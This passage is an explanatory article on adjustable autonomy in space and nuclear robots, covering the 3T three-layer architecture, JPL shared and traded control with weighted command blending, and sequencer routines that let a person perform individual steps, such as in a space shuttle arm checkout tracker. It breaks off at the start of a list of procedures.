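# Adjustable autonomy: how people take over or advise a robot at different layers of its control software

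## Three layers of robot software and the ways a person can intervene

A robot has adjustable autonomy if its degree of independence can change while it is running. A human operator usually makes the change, but another computer or the robot's own software can too. Engineers at NASA and several universities worked on the idea through the 1990s, mostly with space robots in mind. Many of them used the same kind of three-layer control software, with fast motor control at the bottom, step-by-step task execution in the middle and planning at the top. A person can step in at any layer, and the layer determines what they have to tell the robot and how quickly they have to react.

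NASA became interested in adjustable autonomy partly because maintaining a base takes so much crew time. Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues (1998), in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, worked from a 600-day schedule for a crew on the Martian surface that allowed each person one hour a day for monitoring, inspecting, calibrating, maintaining and repairing the base. In a recent 90-day test in a sealed chamber at NASA's Johnson Space Center, four crew members had spent roughly 1.5 hours a day on maintenance and repair alone, even though they had round-the-clock support from engineers on the ground and only a small part of the equipment a Mars base would need. Debra Schreckenghost, who built adjustable autonomy systems at the Houston company TRACLabs, traces the growth of automation at NASA to cuts in operations staff on Earth as well as to better technology.

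So the machines had to run mostly unattended. They also had to let people intervene, because the robots couldn't do some jobs and nobody could list in advance what a rover would encounter on Mars. Dorais and colleagues add that much of the effort in building a fully autonomous rover goes into situations it will probably never face, and that a rover that can call a human for help is simpler to design.

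### The three layers

The division into layers came out of a dispute about how robots should use plans. Traditional robot software sensed the surroundings, computed a plan and then carried it out. In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed dropping the plans and connecting many narrow behaviors directly to the sensors and motors. Bonasso, Firby and colleagues (1997), in *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents*, agreed that the traditional approach had serious shortcomings but thought Brooks had gone too far. They kept the planner but no longer used it for fast and routine work. Their architecture was called 3T after its three tiers. By then they had been developing it for eight years and had used all or part of it on robots at Johnson Space Center, the MITRE Corporation and the University of Chicago.

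The skill layer turns sensor readings into motor commands in cycles on the order of milliseconds. A skill is a small program with declared inputs and outputs. One might track a handle by camera, another might move the hand toward a target, and a third might close the gripper on contact. Skills that are switched on together form a network in which the output of one feeds the input of the next. Some skills, called events, only check for a condition, such as the arm having arrived, and report it to the layer above.

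The middle layer, the sequencer, turns a task into instructions that switch skills on and off. It works in tenths of a second. Its routines are Reactive Action Packages, or RAPs, a format that James Firby developed at Yale. A RAP contains a test for whether the task is done and one or more methods for doing it, each with the circumstances in which it applies. Bonasso and colleagues give the example of docking with a spacecraft. If the hull is magnetic, the RAP has the robot approach and attach with a magnet; if not, the robot approaches and uses a gripper. Either way, the RAP then waits for an event signaling that the robot has docked.

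The planner takes seconds to tens of seconds to turn goals into a partially ordered list of tasks. It reasons about time, resources and who should do what. The planner in 3T was the Adversarial Planner, which was originally written to reason about opponents. It also proved useful for cooperation because it could already represent agents it did not control, such as a person working beside the robot.

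All three layers run at the same time, and the connection between the lower two is deliberately narrow. Skills exchange camera images and sonar readings among themselves, but the sequencer mostly enables or disables skills and receives short reports of events. An operator who intervenes at the skill level so deals with positions and movements, while one working higher up deals with statements such as "docked." The upper two layers are also easier for a person to change. Programmers have to fix the possible connections between skills in advance and usually compile them, whereas the sequencer and planner interpret their instructions as they run. Bonasso and colleagues therefore recommend putting any routine that an operator will need to modify during operation in one of the upper two layers.

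Not every 3T robot had a planner. Chip, a trash-collecting robot at the University of Chicago, had only skills and a sequencer. It ran for several hours at a stretch and picked up hundreds of pieces of trash over many trials.

### Removing a battery

A battery change shows the layers working together. In *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*, Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues (1999) built a robot arm and a mock experiment bay, the TaskBoard, modeled on equipment that might need servicing in space. A heat-shielding blanket and a bolted cover protect the bay. The bay holds a battery with a handle, which the robot has to find by camera because it does not have the position in advance.

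The operator first chooses tasks from a menu. The planner returns a schedule that assigns each task a time and an agent, either the robot or a person. The operator can change the times and agents and ask for a new plan as often as necessary before pressing "Go." The planner then releases the first task, removing the blanket, to the sequencer. A person does this task because the arm is not dexterous enough. The sequencer enables an event that uses the color camera to check whether the blanket is off. When the event fires, the sequencer notifies the planner, which moves on to the next task.

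For the battery, the planner starts a RAP called "remove battery," which goes through these steps:

1. It asks the vision system whether the handle is there, and where.
2. It moves the arm to a point just above the handle. The camera keeps updating the position, so the arm still gets there if the battery shifts.
3. It lowers the arm and commands the gripper to close. The gripper skill keeps closing until the contact switches touch.
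4. An event compares the opening of the gripper with the width of the handle. If they match, the event reports a good grasp. If they don't, the RAP gets an error and tries again.
5. After a good grasp, the RAP lifts the battery clear, carries it to a holding place beside the arm and sets it down.

The planner can then mark the task complete and start the next one. Very little information has passed upward, just confirmation to the sequencer that the grasp was good and to the planner that the battery was out.

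Such short reports can be wrong. A gripper that had closed on another object of the same width would pass the check in step 4. Similarly, Kortenkamp and colleagues would let users take over partly because the arm may have moved to the wrong place without the control software detecting it. Their other reasons include that the robot may lack the sensing to find an object, or that the operator may want practice with the arm. Their paper explains the mechanism but gives no count of trials or failures, so it is better evidence of how the design was supposed to work than of how reliably it did.

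Lower layers also pass failures they cannot repair up to higher layers. Bonasso and colleagues describe a simulated space station robot and let users break its arms and grippers during a job. When one arm failed, the sequencer substituted the other, and the planner adjusted its assignments for later tasks. More drastic failures made the planner abandon all the work at a site. After enough of these, it dropped the whole plan and sent the robot back to its dock.

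### From teleoperation to teaming

Engineers had names for ways of dividing work between a person and a machine well before 3T. In teleoperation, a person commands the robot's movements directly and continuously from a distance, for example by steering the gripper down onto the battery with a joystick. In supervisory control, the person gives goals or instructions, watches, and steps in when needed, while the machine runs the fast control loops.

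In traded control, the person and the robot take turns. The robot might bring its arm to the battery, wait while a person makes the grasp, and then carry on by itself. In shared control, both act on the same movement at the same time, and the software combines their commands. For example, the operator pushes the gripper forward while the computer keeps it level. Researchers in other fields still disagree about which is preferable, and de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debate the question for cars in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*.

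*Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues, 1997) arranges the ways a person can intervene on a five-step scale and matches each step to a part of 3T. A diagram in *Three NASA Application Domains for Integrated Planning, Scheduling and Execution* (Kortenkamp, Schreckenghost and Bonasso, 1998) labels what the person sends at each point where they can intervene.

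| Mode | Who does what | What the person sends | Where it enters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teaming | Robots and people each have full autonomy and communicate to get a complicated task done | Goals | Planner |
| Supervisory | The robot works nearly alone; a person watches constantly and can stop or correct it | Tasks | Sequencer |
| Traded | The robot does most tasks alone; a person sometimes takes complete control, then gives it back | Tasks or way points | Sequencer and skill layer |
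| Guided | A person leads throughout; the robot helps with things like obstacle avoidance or grasping | Way points | Skill layer |
| Teleoperation | A person controls every movement | Motor commands | The motor servos, bypassing all three layers |

The table simplifies the scale. The 1997 paper acknowledges that traded control is a mixture of supervisory and guided control. Traded control was also the only step for which the team had seriously developed a robot system. Shared control has no row of its own. The closest is guided control, in which the robot may steer around an obstacle while the person directs the arm.

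An operator with "full manual control" could have either a good deal of protection or none. At the bottom of the scale, teleoperation bypasses the architecture completely, so no skill prevents a collision and no event reports what the person has done. But the same 1997 paper also uses "tele-operated" for one of the level-of-autonomy settings inside the sequencer, where the person controls the movement and the RAPs keep monitoring. On the TaskBoard, too, manual commands passed through the control software, which still kept the arm within its joint limits.

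### What "more autonomous" means

Many automated systems have a switch with two positions, automatic and manual, and the user has to pick one. Dorais and colleagues defined adjustable autonomy in contrast to this: the system has many levels of autonomy and can move from one to another without stopping work. They then listed four things that "level" could refer to, using a rover as the example:

- The complexity of the commands it can execute. Finding evidence of layering in a rock takes more autonomy than driving straight for 10 meters.
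- The number of subsystems under automatic control. A rover that runs its wheels and its science instruments has more autonomy than one that runs only the wheels.
- The circumstances in which the system overrides a person, for instance by blocking a command that would cause harm.
- The length of time it can operate autonomously, such as a year instead of a day.

These can vary independently. A rover crossing a long stretch of flat, uninteresting ground might drive for days without help while following a simple order to reach a certain point. A crew member who wants a better look at something could take over the camera while the rover keeps driving itself, which reduces the number of subsystems under automatic control and need not change anything else. Or the crew member could drive by hand, giving the simplest commands, while the software still prevents them from overturning the rover or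 draining its batteries. It would be hard to say in which case the rover is most autonomous.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed a single scale of ten levels for dividing decisions between a person and a computer. At the lowest level, the person does everything. At the next few levels, the computer offers options and, higher up, recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. From level 7 upward it acts on its own, and the levels differ in whether it tells the person afterward. The scale distinguishes kinds of permission well, but it does not measure how many subsystems are involved or how long the machine can work alone.

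Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the single scale of automation into four, for gathering information, analyzing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the action. Each of these can be automated to a different degree. *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* gives the example of a technology that automates most of the deciding but little of the acting, which has no clear level on the older single-number scales.

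The TaskBoard contained the reverse case. Besides the battery, the bay held a set of crystals, green if ready and red if not. The robot found the green ones and held each in front of the cameras. A human expert then decided whether to put the crystal back or replace it, and the robot did as instructed. Apart from the expert's decision, both the information gathering and the action were almost entirely automatic.

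## Taking over or sharing movement in space and nuclear telerobots

An operator who steps in at the skill layer has to supply the actual movements. Industry had long used this kind of control in places with high radiation. Szakaly, Kim and Bejczy describe the usual equipment, a pair of matching arms, in *Force-Reflective Teleoperated System with Shared and Compliant Control Capabilities*. The operator moves a master arm, and a second arm in the dangerous area copies its position, direction and speed. If the remote arm meets an obstacle and lags behind, the electronics turn the difference between the two arms' joint positions into a force on the operator's hand. Neither arm can generate movement automatically.

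At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, Hayati and Venkataraman (1992) designed a system for space robots that accepts commands from both a human operator and automatic control. They described it in *Bilevel Shared Control for Teleoperators*, a patent filed in 1990. They thought the operator alone could be made responsible for keeping the arm stable in a nuclear plant, but not in space, where signal delay makes that much harder. They also didn't think automatic control could replace the person, because it could not handle large variations that its models left out, and people on the spot had often found and solved problems in space.

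### The JPL telerobots

JPL began its telerobot program in 1985. *Design and implementation of a robot control system* (Hayati and Venkataraman, 1989) reported preliminary results from a system that could follow a hand controller, an automatic planner, or a combination of the two. *The JPL Telerobot Manipulator Control and Mechanization Subsystem (MCM)*, by Hayati, Lee and colleagues, describes the hardware. Two Puma 560 industrial arms performed the tasks, and a third pointed a pair of cameras. Each arm had a wrist sensor that measured forces and torques. The operator used two hand controllers, which moved in six degrees of freedom (three of translation and three of rotation) and had motors that pushed back when the robot touched something. The software computed a new target 200 times a second for one arm or 100 times a second for two, while the joint motors ran their own control loop 1,000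 times a second.

Hayati and colleagues divided shared control by direction: the operator controls some directions of movement and the automatic system controls the others.

Their example of a job that mixes manual and automatic control is removing a bolt. The operator first asks for manual control of one arm. While she drives it, the planning software keeps receiving the arm's position and checks that it stays out of forbidden areas. She then helps the vision system locate the bolt to within a few millimeters, and the camera arm measures the remaining gap between tool and bolt head more exactly. Finally, she gives a single high-level command, and the software positions the arm, removes the bolt and reports success or failure.

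JPL's next system separated the operator's station from the robot's. In *A local-remote telerobot system for time-delayed traded and shared control*, Backes, Tso and colleagues (1991) put an adjustable delay between the two to imitate an operator on Earth and an arm in orbit. The interface, described in *UMI* (Backes and Tso, 1990), let the operator store several basic actions as a sequence and run them on a graphics simulator before trying them on the arms.

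Backes, in *Supervised Autonomous Control, Shared Control, and Teleoperation for Space Servicing*, then used one general routine for a range of repair jobs. The routine could draw on six sources of movement:

- a planned path
- the hand controller
- force control, which moves the arm until the contact force reaches a set value
- a small back-and-forth shaking, useful for freeing a stuck pin
- a push away from joint limits
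- "virtual springs" that pull the arm back toward the planned path

Every 10 milliseconds the routine combined whichever sources the job needed. The inputs for each job specified which directions the hand controller could affect and what contact forces the software should maintain. This is how Backes divided some of the work:

| Job | What the person controlled | What the software did |
| --- | --- | --- |
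| Starting a circuit card in its slot | The card's movement, guided by the camera view | Relieved contact forces between card and slot |
| Seating the card | Nothing | Slid it in with 15 newtons, then pushed with 60 |
| Cleaning a dome | Two directions along the surface, plus rotation about the line perpendicular to it | Pressed with 20 newtons and kept the pad flat |
| Opening a door | Rotation about the hinge | Relieved forces at the knob |
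| Unscrewing a bolt | Nothing | Pressed with 5 newtons, applied 6 newton-meters of torque and stopped after 90 degrees |

If the pad tilted and touched the dome off center, the 20-newton force rotated the pad flat again. The operator could polish wherever they liked but could not press hard enough with the hand controller to cause damage.

### A rule for combining commands

For a single direction of movement, the simplest way to combine a person's command with an automatic one is a weighted average. Let h be the person's command for the next control cycle and a the automatic command. With a weight s between 0 and 1, the arm receives

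u = s·h + (1 − s)·a

The weights add up to 1 so that when the person and the software both command a movement of 1 millimeter, the arm moves 1 millimeter and not 2.

An arm moving in space has six directions, and each can have its own weight. If h and a now stand for lists of six commands, the weights go on the diagonal of a matrix S, with zeros everywhere else. With I as the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal, the rule becomes

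u = S·h + (I − S)·a

A diagonal entry of 1 in the matrix S gives the person control of that direction, an entry of 0 gives it to the software, and a value in between blends the two. The zeros off the diagonal keep the directions separate, so a sideways push on the hand controller cannot produce forward movement. S is the identity matrix I in pure teleoperation and all zeros in full automatic control.

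Hayati and Venkataraman wrote the rule with a weight W on the automatic side, so S equals I − W. Before applying the weights, they use selection matrices to separate the directions in which the system controls motion from those in which it controls force. For example, a tool pressed against a flat panel can slide along the panel but cannot move into it, so the system controls motion along the panel and force against it. The system then applies the weights to motion commands and force commands separately.

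The software can add the two commands only if they use the same coordinates. The hand controller has its own axes, while "sideways" and "forward" in the task depend on how the slot or panel is oriented. JPL converted the operator's movements in two stages. Computers at the operator's station converted them into coordinates fixed to the robot's base, and computers at the robot converted those into the task's coordinates. The second stage depends on the arm's joint angles, and the robot's computers have the most recent values.

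A mistake in this conversion undermines the division of labor. If the task axes are 10 degrees off, about 17% of a sideways hand movement can go into the slot direction (the sine of 10 degrees is 0.17), which the matrix is supposed to keep the person from controlling.

### Inserting a circuit card

Suppose the robot is sliding a circuit card into a slot. The x and y axes run sideways, and z runs into the slot. The person can see where the slot is but has trouble judging how hard the card is pressing. So the person controls x and y, the software controls z, and the diagonal of S is (1, 1, 0). This example leaves out the three rotations to keep the arithmetic short.

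For the z direction, the software compares the desired contact force with the measured one and turns the difference into a small movement:

a_z = k × (desired force − measured force)

Backes used a gain k of 0.01 millimeters per newton and a desired force of 15 newtons when sliding a card toward its connector. The hand movements in this example are made up. During one 10-millisecond cycle, the person moves the controller by 0.03 millimeters in x, −0.01 in y and, without meaning to, 0.05 in z. The sensor reads 5 newtons. The software's z command is then 0.01 × (15 − 5), or 0.10 millimeters, and the arm receives:

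- x: 1 × 0.03 + 0 × 0 = 0.03 millimeters
- y: 1 × (−0.01) + 0 × 0 = −0.01 millimeters
- z: 0 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.10 = 0.10 millimeters

The card moves sideways as the person directed, and the accidental forward push has no effect. Once the contact force reaches 15 newtons, the z command falls to zero and the card stops advancing. If the force rises to 20 newtons, the command becomes −0.05 millimeters and the arm moves back.

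Now suppose a designer decides to let the person help with the pushing and changes the z weight from 0 to 0.5. In this cycle the arm moves forward by 0.075 millimeters, which looks harmless. The problem appears when the card meets resistance. The arm stops advancing only when the two contributions cancel out, which happens at

contact force = desired force + s × h_z / ((1 − s) × k)

If the person's hand keeps moving forward at the same slow speed of 5 millimeters a second, the force settles at 20 newtons, even though the software is still regulating toward 15. With a weight of 0.9, it settles at 60 newtons, the same force that Backes used to push a card fully into its connector.

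This is a strong reason to keep the weights at 0 or 1 in directions where the arm is touching something. A blend is safer in free space, where a wrong command causes a position error rather than a growing force. Hayati and Venkataraman adopted a similar rule because of delay. When the delay is significant, their system lets the person modify motion but leaves forces entirely to the software.

The right assignment can also change partway through an insertion. Aldridge, Bluethmann and colleagues give an example in *Control Architecture for the Robonaut Space Humanoid*, which describes a humanoid robot that NASA's Johnson Space Center was building to help astronauts. The force-control software starts by letting the arm yield only along z, the direction of insertion. When the tip catches on something, the position error and force along y both become high, so the software lets the arm yield in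 that direction too and reports the change. The task software treats this as a sign that something has gone wrong, moves the arm away and sets up another attempt. No person is steering in this example. A person who was steering would suddenly feel the arm respond differently in a direction they thought they controlled, so the report would need to reach them as well.

### Adding corrections to a command

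The JPL systems often added the operator's and the software's commands together instead of averaging them. In Szakaly and colleagues' setup, the operator's command stays at full strength and the software adds a correction based on the contact force. The robot's hand then yields on contact, as if a spring and a damper connected it to the arm.

To compute the correction, the software passes the force reading through a low-pass filter, which smooths out fast changes, and multiplies it by a gain. A higher gain makes the hand softer, but the system then needs more damping to stay stable, which makes it sluggish. Without the filter, the system became unstable. With a pure integrator in place of the filter, the hand did not tend to return to its normal position, and after a few runs it reached the end of its correction range.

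With the filtered version, an operator could put a peg in a hole in half a minute to a minute. Compliance also let the operator do this despite a delay of several seconds, which was impossible with a stiff arm.

Commands that are added together can work against each other, though. Backes told the software to open a door by 30 degrees while force control relieved any force at the knob. With the virtual springs switched off, the door opened by at most 21.6 degrees and then began to swing shut under its own weight, because the force control was relieving the force that the planned path applied to push it open. With the springs on, the door opened the full 30 degrees. Both commands came from software, but an operator who pushes on a yielding arm could have the same problem.

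Combining commands can also cause errors in the software above the skill layer. Hayati and Venkataraman point out that the automatic planner evaluates the task as if the arm had followed the planner's own command. If the arm followed a combined command instead, that evaluation can be wrong. Their solution was to send the combined command back to the planner, so that it could compare the arm's movement with the command the arm had received.

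### Switching without a jump

Traded control uses only the two extremes of the rule. When S equals I, the person controls the arm, and when S is zero, the software does. Switching between them is difficult because the arm goes from following one command to following the other within a single cycle. Suppose the hand controller's position corresponds to a point 40 millimeters to the left of where the automatic routine left the arm. If the software treats that point as the new target, it commands the arm to move 40 millimeters in 10 milliseconds, or 4 meters per second, and the arm will lurch as far as its motors and speed limits allow.

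JPL avoided this by using changes in the hand's position instead of the position itself. In Hayati and colleagues' system, manual control starts with a program that holds the arm where it is, and the software adds the operator's hand movements to that position. The hand has not moved yet at the moment of takeover, so the new command matches the last one. The system switches between the person and the software by running a different program. Shared control needs little extra work, because the hand movements can be added to a planned path as easily as to a fixed position.

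Szakaly and colleagues also transmitted only small changes, a whole number from −7 to +7 for each direction in each cycle. This capped the arm's speed and kept transmission errors from doing much harm. It also made it easy for operators to reposition their hands. At the end of the controller's range, they could disconnect it, move it back to the center and reconnect while the arm stayed still, much as people lift a computer mouse at the edge of a desk.

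The combination rule also lets the software raise a weight gradually from 0 to 1 instead of switching it at once. Each step then changes the command by the change in weight times the disagreement between the two sources. Spread over 100 cycles in one second, the 40-millimeter disagreement becomes steps of 0.4 millimeters and a speed of 40 millimeters per second. During that second, the arm passes through positions that neither the person nor the software commanded, so this is a poor way to hand over an arm in a tight space.

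Matching the position is not always enough. An arm that is moving when a person takes over with a still hand will stop abruptly, even though its position does not jump. An arm that is pressing on something will keep pressing if it holds its place. The routine Backes used added an ending phase to each automatic movement to reduce leftover forces. In this phase, the planned motion stopped, but force control continued until the forces or speeds dropped below chosen limits or time ran out.

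### How 3T let a person take over

The designers of 3T wanted to let people take over without needing a second set of skills for manual control. In 1997, Kortenkamp and colleagues gave the example of a skill that moves the end of an arm while avoiding obstacles. The skill needs a set point, the position to move toward, which either another skill or a person can supply. The obstacle avoidance works the same way in both cases.

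Two years later, Kortenkamp and colleagues applied the same idea in the software for the TaskBoard, the mock experiment bay with the battery and the crystals. One skill read joint positions from the operator's screen, and another converted a named location from the sequencer into joint positions. Both sent their results to a third skill, which passed them through a chain of filters and on to the arm. The sequencer could change the mode of these skills while they were running. Sensor readings came back along a separate path that every skill could use.

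To take over, the operator clicked a button for the level of autonomy and chose "manual." The sequencer brought its current task to a safe stop, then switched on the skills for manual control. The operator could move a wireframe model of the arm on the screen and, when it looked right, press "send" to move the real arm there. The operator could give control back at any time, and the sequencer would check the state of the world before continuing.

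This way of taking over largely avoids the jump, because the arm is at rest when the person gets control and there is no hand controller whose position could differ from the arm's. The operator can also look at the result before committing to it. However, this method is slower, and someone moving a model on a screen feels no force on their hand, so it should work better for nudging an arm to the right place above a battery than for working a card into a tight slot. It also does not share control in the JPL sense, because the person and the sequencer use the same path to the arm at different times.

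The joint limits that remained in force during manual control keep the robot from bending too far, but do not by themselves keep it from hitting the experiment bay. The routine Backes used had broader protection, since it also stopped the arm if contact forces or torques grew too large or if sensor-driven corrections took it too far from its path. In Robonaut, as Aldridge and colleagues explain, each software module checks the commands it receives, whether from a teleoperator or from other software, and can change or reject them.

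### Whether to share or to trade

The great advantage of traded control is that everyone can know who is controlling the arm. The person can also do something else while the software works. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, think that trading may be preferable when the system can recognize that it needs a person early enough for them to rejoin the task. They favor sharing when conditions can quickly change beyond what the robot's designers planned for. A person who keeps a hand on the controls the whole time should be more aware of what the robot is doing and of its limits.

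Their argument depends on the person being able to feel or see the robot's contribution. Abbink and colleagues make it a design principle that each party should directly perceive how the other is shaping its intent, without waiting to see where the machine ends up. Combining two commands in software does not guarantee that. One of the methods that Hayati and Venkataraman patented mixes the commands "without either the autonomous or the teleoperator being aware of their contribution." Elsewhere in the patent, the hand controller gives the operator some feedback by reproducing contact forces and, in free directions, pushing back according to the difference between the commanded and actual movement. But an operator who feels resistance still may not know whether it comes from the workpiece or the software.

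Responsibility is unclear for the same reason. In the card example with a weight of 0.9, the contact force was 60 newtons, although the software's target was 15 and the person never specified a force. If the card cracks, it is hard to tell whose command cracked it. With weights of 0 and 1, it is much easier to tell, because either the person or the software controls each direction at any given moment. Dividing control by direction therefore keeps much of the clarity of trading control while the person stays involved. It works only where the job can be separated along the axes, as polishing a dome can.

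Some experiments support sharing control, mostly in comparison with purely manual control. *Performance evaluation of a six-axis generalized force-reflecting teleoperator* covers more than 100 hours of work by five trained operators, with and without force feedback and with control shared between the operator and local sensors. Szakaly and colleagues, who used similar equipment at JPL, report that force feedback reduced the time and total force that tasks required, and that shared control brought further improvements.

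Das, Zak and colleagues, in *Performance Experiments with Alternative Advanced Teleoperator Control Modes*, criticized the statistics in much of the earlier research, in which results were mainly judged by eye. They designed a more careful test based on a satellite that astronauts had repaired in orbit in 1984. Seven people removed and reinserted a screw on a mock-up three times in each of seven control modes, in random order. Some modes returned forces to the operator's hand, and some had the remote arm yield automatically. Das and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which automatic yielding led to lower contact forces than force feedback did. But a person steered the arm in all seven of their modes, so the experiment could not show whether handing the screw over to an automatic routine would be better.

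A direct comparison of shared and traded control would settle the choice between them. Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that researchers, themselves included, had usually tested shared control against manual control, and that solid evidence was lacking for their view that sharing could reduce the known problems of traded control. There is a good case for sharing in contact tasks, where software can regulate force more reliably than a distant operator can. Sharing may plausibly also keep operators more alert than trading does, but these experiments did not test that.

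## Letting a person carry out steps inside the task sequencer

Taking over at the sequencer is simpler than steering the arm. The person does one named step, such as closing the gripper, and the robot does the steps before and after it. Kortenkamp and colleagues, who were beginning to add traded control to 3T in 1997, called the sequencer the crucial layer because it connects the skills with the planner. All their early work on letting people take over was in this layer.

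Much of the sequencer's appeal is that its steps are a practical size to hand to a person. The planner's tasks are often too big, since a person who wants to make one awkward grasp may not want to do the whole battery change. Motor commands are too small, because the software issues many of them every second and nobody could take on just one. A sequencer step like "grasp the handle" takes a few seconds, has a name a person understands, and ends in a result the software can check. However, the team had not yet tried traded control through the planner, so their preference for the sequencer rested on design reasoning and early experience, not an experiment comparing the layers.

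### How a RAP carries out a step

The best-documented example is the space shuttle's robot arm, the Remote Manipulator System. Astronauts operated it from the rear of the flight deck with two hand controllers and several switch panels, while flight controllers on the ground followed each procedure and looked for faults and mistakes. NASA wanted onboard software to do some of the flight controllers' work. Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Whitney (1997), in *Using a Robot Control Architecture to Automate Space Shuttle Operations*, describe a prototype that tracked the crew's procedures. They built it from the lower two layers of 3T and left the planner for later. On a simulator, the same software could also run the arm by itself, which the real shuttle's equipment did not yet allow.

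One of the procedures was the single drive test, in which a crew member moves each joint in both directions to make sure that it responds. The RAP for this test has three main parts:

- **Goal test.** The RAP checks the sequencer's memory for whether all the joints have been tested. If they have, it ends without doing anything.
- **Preconditions.** The arm must have power, its initialization must be complete, and it must be in a particular starting position. The first two facts are in memory. For the third, the sequencer asks the skill layer for the current joint angles.
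- **Method.** There are six steps: set a switch to display joint angles, turn the brakes off, select single-joint mode, confirm that the arm is still, test all the joints, and turn the brakes back on.

Most of these steps are themselves small RAPs, called primitives, that deal directly with the skills. The primitive for setting the first switch works as follows:

1. It asks the skill layer for the position of the switch. If the position is already correct, the step is complete.
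2. Otherwise, it enables two skills together. One commands the new setting, and the other, an event, watches for the setting to change.
3. It waits up to 15 seconds for the event to report.
4. It disables both skills and repeats the goal test.
5. If the switch is still in the wrong position, it tries again, up to two more times. After that the primitive fails, which makes the whole joint-test method fail, and the sequencer starts that method again.

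With these settings, the primitive can handle a data gap of about 45 seconds. Restarting the larger method allows for a longer gap.

Firby (1987), in *An Investigation into Reactive Planning in Complex Domains*, proposed RAPs as a single way to handle both monitoring and replanning when the surroundings are uncertain. This early version treated each basic action as an indivisible unit with a clear end, and did not separate commanding an action from watching for its result. Firby (1993), in *Interfacing the RAP System to Real-Time Control*, explained why this suited real robots badly. A robot might pick up a cup by wrapping its hand around it, which touch sensors in the palm would confirm, or by pinching the rim, which sensors in the fingertips would confirm. Firby therefore proposed that a RAP should start a set of skills and then wait for whichever signals fit the situation. Because the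 watching no longer depended on the commanding, programmers could later remove the robot's command from a step and leave the rest unchanged.

### Replacing the robot's command with a message

The step that moves a single joint shows how this works. When the arm runs autonomously, the RAP picks a joint and direction it has not tested yet, and a skill drives the joint for a set time. An event then reports which joint moved, in which direction, and whether the response was normal. It can also report that the joint stalled or was sluggish, that its speed sensor gave a reversed reading, or that nothing moved within 15 seconds.

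To let a person do this step, Bonasso and colleagues added a level-of-autonomy check to each of the existing methods and wrote one new method for teleoperation. The following reconstruction leaves out the original programming syntax and merges the lines that the methods have in common:

```
routine: test the next joint

  look up the level of autonomy for this routine

  if it is semi-autonomous:
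      ask the operator whether the robot or a person does this step

  if the robot does it:
      pick a joint and direction not yet tested
      start driving that joint in that direction

  if a person does it:
      display "There are N more joints to test"

  wait up to 15 seconds for the joint-response event
  record which joint moved, the direction and the result
  disable the skills that this step enabled
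```

The event and the record-keeping are the same whether the robot or a person moves the joint. The programmers did not need to add any robot skills for the human version, and apart from a general function for displaying messages, they did not have to change any of the RAPs above the primitives.

The message doesn't specify which joint to move, because crew members had asked the team for an unobtrusive monitor designed for people who already knew the job. The RAP therefore sets the order of the tests only when the robot does them; otherwise the person chooses. The order doesn't affect the larger routine, which repeats the step as long as each repetition tests something new, and finishes when every joint has moved in both directions.

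Each primitive has its own level of autonomy, so an operator could assign all the joint movements to a person and leave the switches and brakes to the software, or the reverse.

### Asking before every step

In the semi-autonomous setting, the software asks the operator who should do each primitive step just before it happens. The operator can assign that one step to the robot or to a person, or can let either of them take over from there, which ends the questions. Kortenkamp and colleagues thought this was perhaps the most useful of the three settings. In an example from StationWorld, their simulated space station, a robot has to pick up and stow a light. The operator does the grasp by hand and chooses "robot takes over" at the next question, and the robot then stows the light without asking anything else.

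This lets a person choose at the last moment, when they can see whether the grasp looks difficult, but they also have to answer many questions. The single drive test has five primitive steps besides the joint movements, and six joints moving in two directions add another 12, so an operator in semi-autonomous mode could face 17 questions during one routine check. The number falls a little if some switches are already in the right position, because those steps end before the software has to choose who does them. But the operator still has to stay nearby throughout, and loses the free time that traded control is supposed to provide. They may also start to answer automatically, since someone who has approved 11 ordinary joint movements in a row has little reason to think hard about the twelfth.

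Kortenkamp and colleagues were aware of the problem and listed two remedies among the requirements for future versions. Users should be able to select a group of tasks for the robot to carry out without further questions, and to insert breakpoints into an autonomous sequence, where the software would stop and ask whether to change the level of autonomy. With these features, an operator running the single drive test could group the 12 joint movements and set one breakpoint before the brakes come off. The software would then prompt the operator before the arm is first free to move, but not during the joint movements if each joint responds normally.

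Two years later, in the software for the TaskBoard, the mock experiment bay, primitives were still semi-autonomous by default. Kortenkamp and colleagues explain that the user or the planner could also set the mode for a group of primitives by naming an agent for the larger RAP that contained them. Naming a person switched all the primitives in that RAP to teleoperation, and naming the robot switched them to autonomous operation. The user could still change the setting after the RAP had started. The software did not ask who should do a step that only the person or only the robot could do, such as removing the blanket.

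Grouping by RAP is convenient because the groups already exist and have names. It is less useful when the person wants to carry out parts of different routines, such as the second half of one and the beginning of the next. Breakpoints handle that better, but someone has to predict where a question will be worth asking. Kortenkamp and colleagues give no figures on how long people took to answer the questions or how often they changed the robot's course, so their work doesn't show how large the groups should be.

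The settings also differ in what happens when the person refuses to let the robot do a step. In the semi-autonomous setting, the person does the step instead, and the task continues either way. *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures* (Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, 2008) describes a consent setting, added later, in which the software asks for permission before acting. If the person refuses, the step fails and the whole procedure stops. This is safer if the person has noticed something wrong with the plan, but inconvenient if they only wanted to do one step differently.

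### Following a shuttle crew

The team took the tracker from its first code to a live mission between mid-September and mid-November 1996. They wrote 35 RAPs and 75 skills in five staff months: two on the RAPs, two on the skills and their connection to the shuttle's data, and one on learning the procedures from a flight controller with eight years' experience of the arm. They already had a detailed simulator of the arm and could also play back recorded data from earlier missions, which included the noise and gaps that the simulator left out.

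The live test took place during STS-80, a 17-day shuttle flight on which the crew used the arm to handle two satellites. The tracker ran at Johnson Space Center, outside mission control, and received the measurements the shuttle sent to the ground. The crew did not know about it, so all the steps used the teleoperation method and only the engineers saw the messages.

Because the crew didn't announce what they were doing, the engineers first had to work out when each procedure began. They watched for a telltale switch change, such as someone selecting the arm on the control panel, and started the matching RAP by hand. The flight schedule often changed, sometimes with delays of several hours, so they later wrote extra RAPs that waited for these cues.

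The checkout consisted of five procedures:

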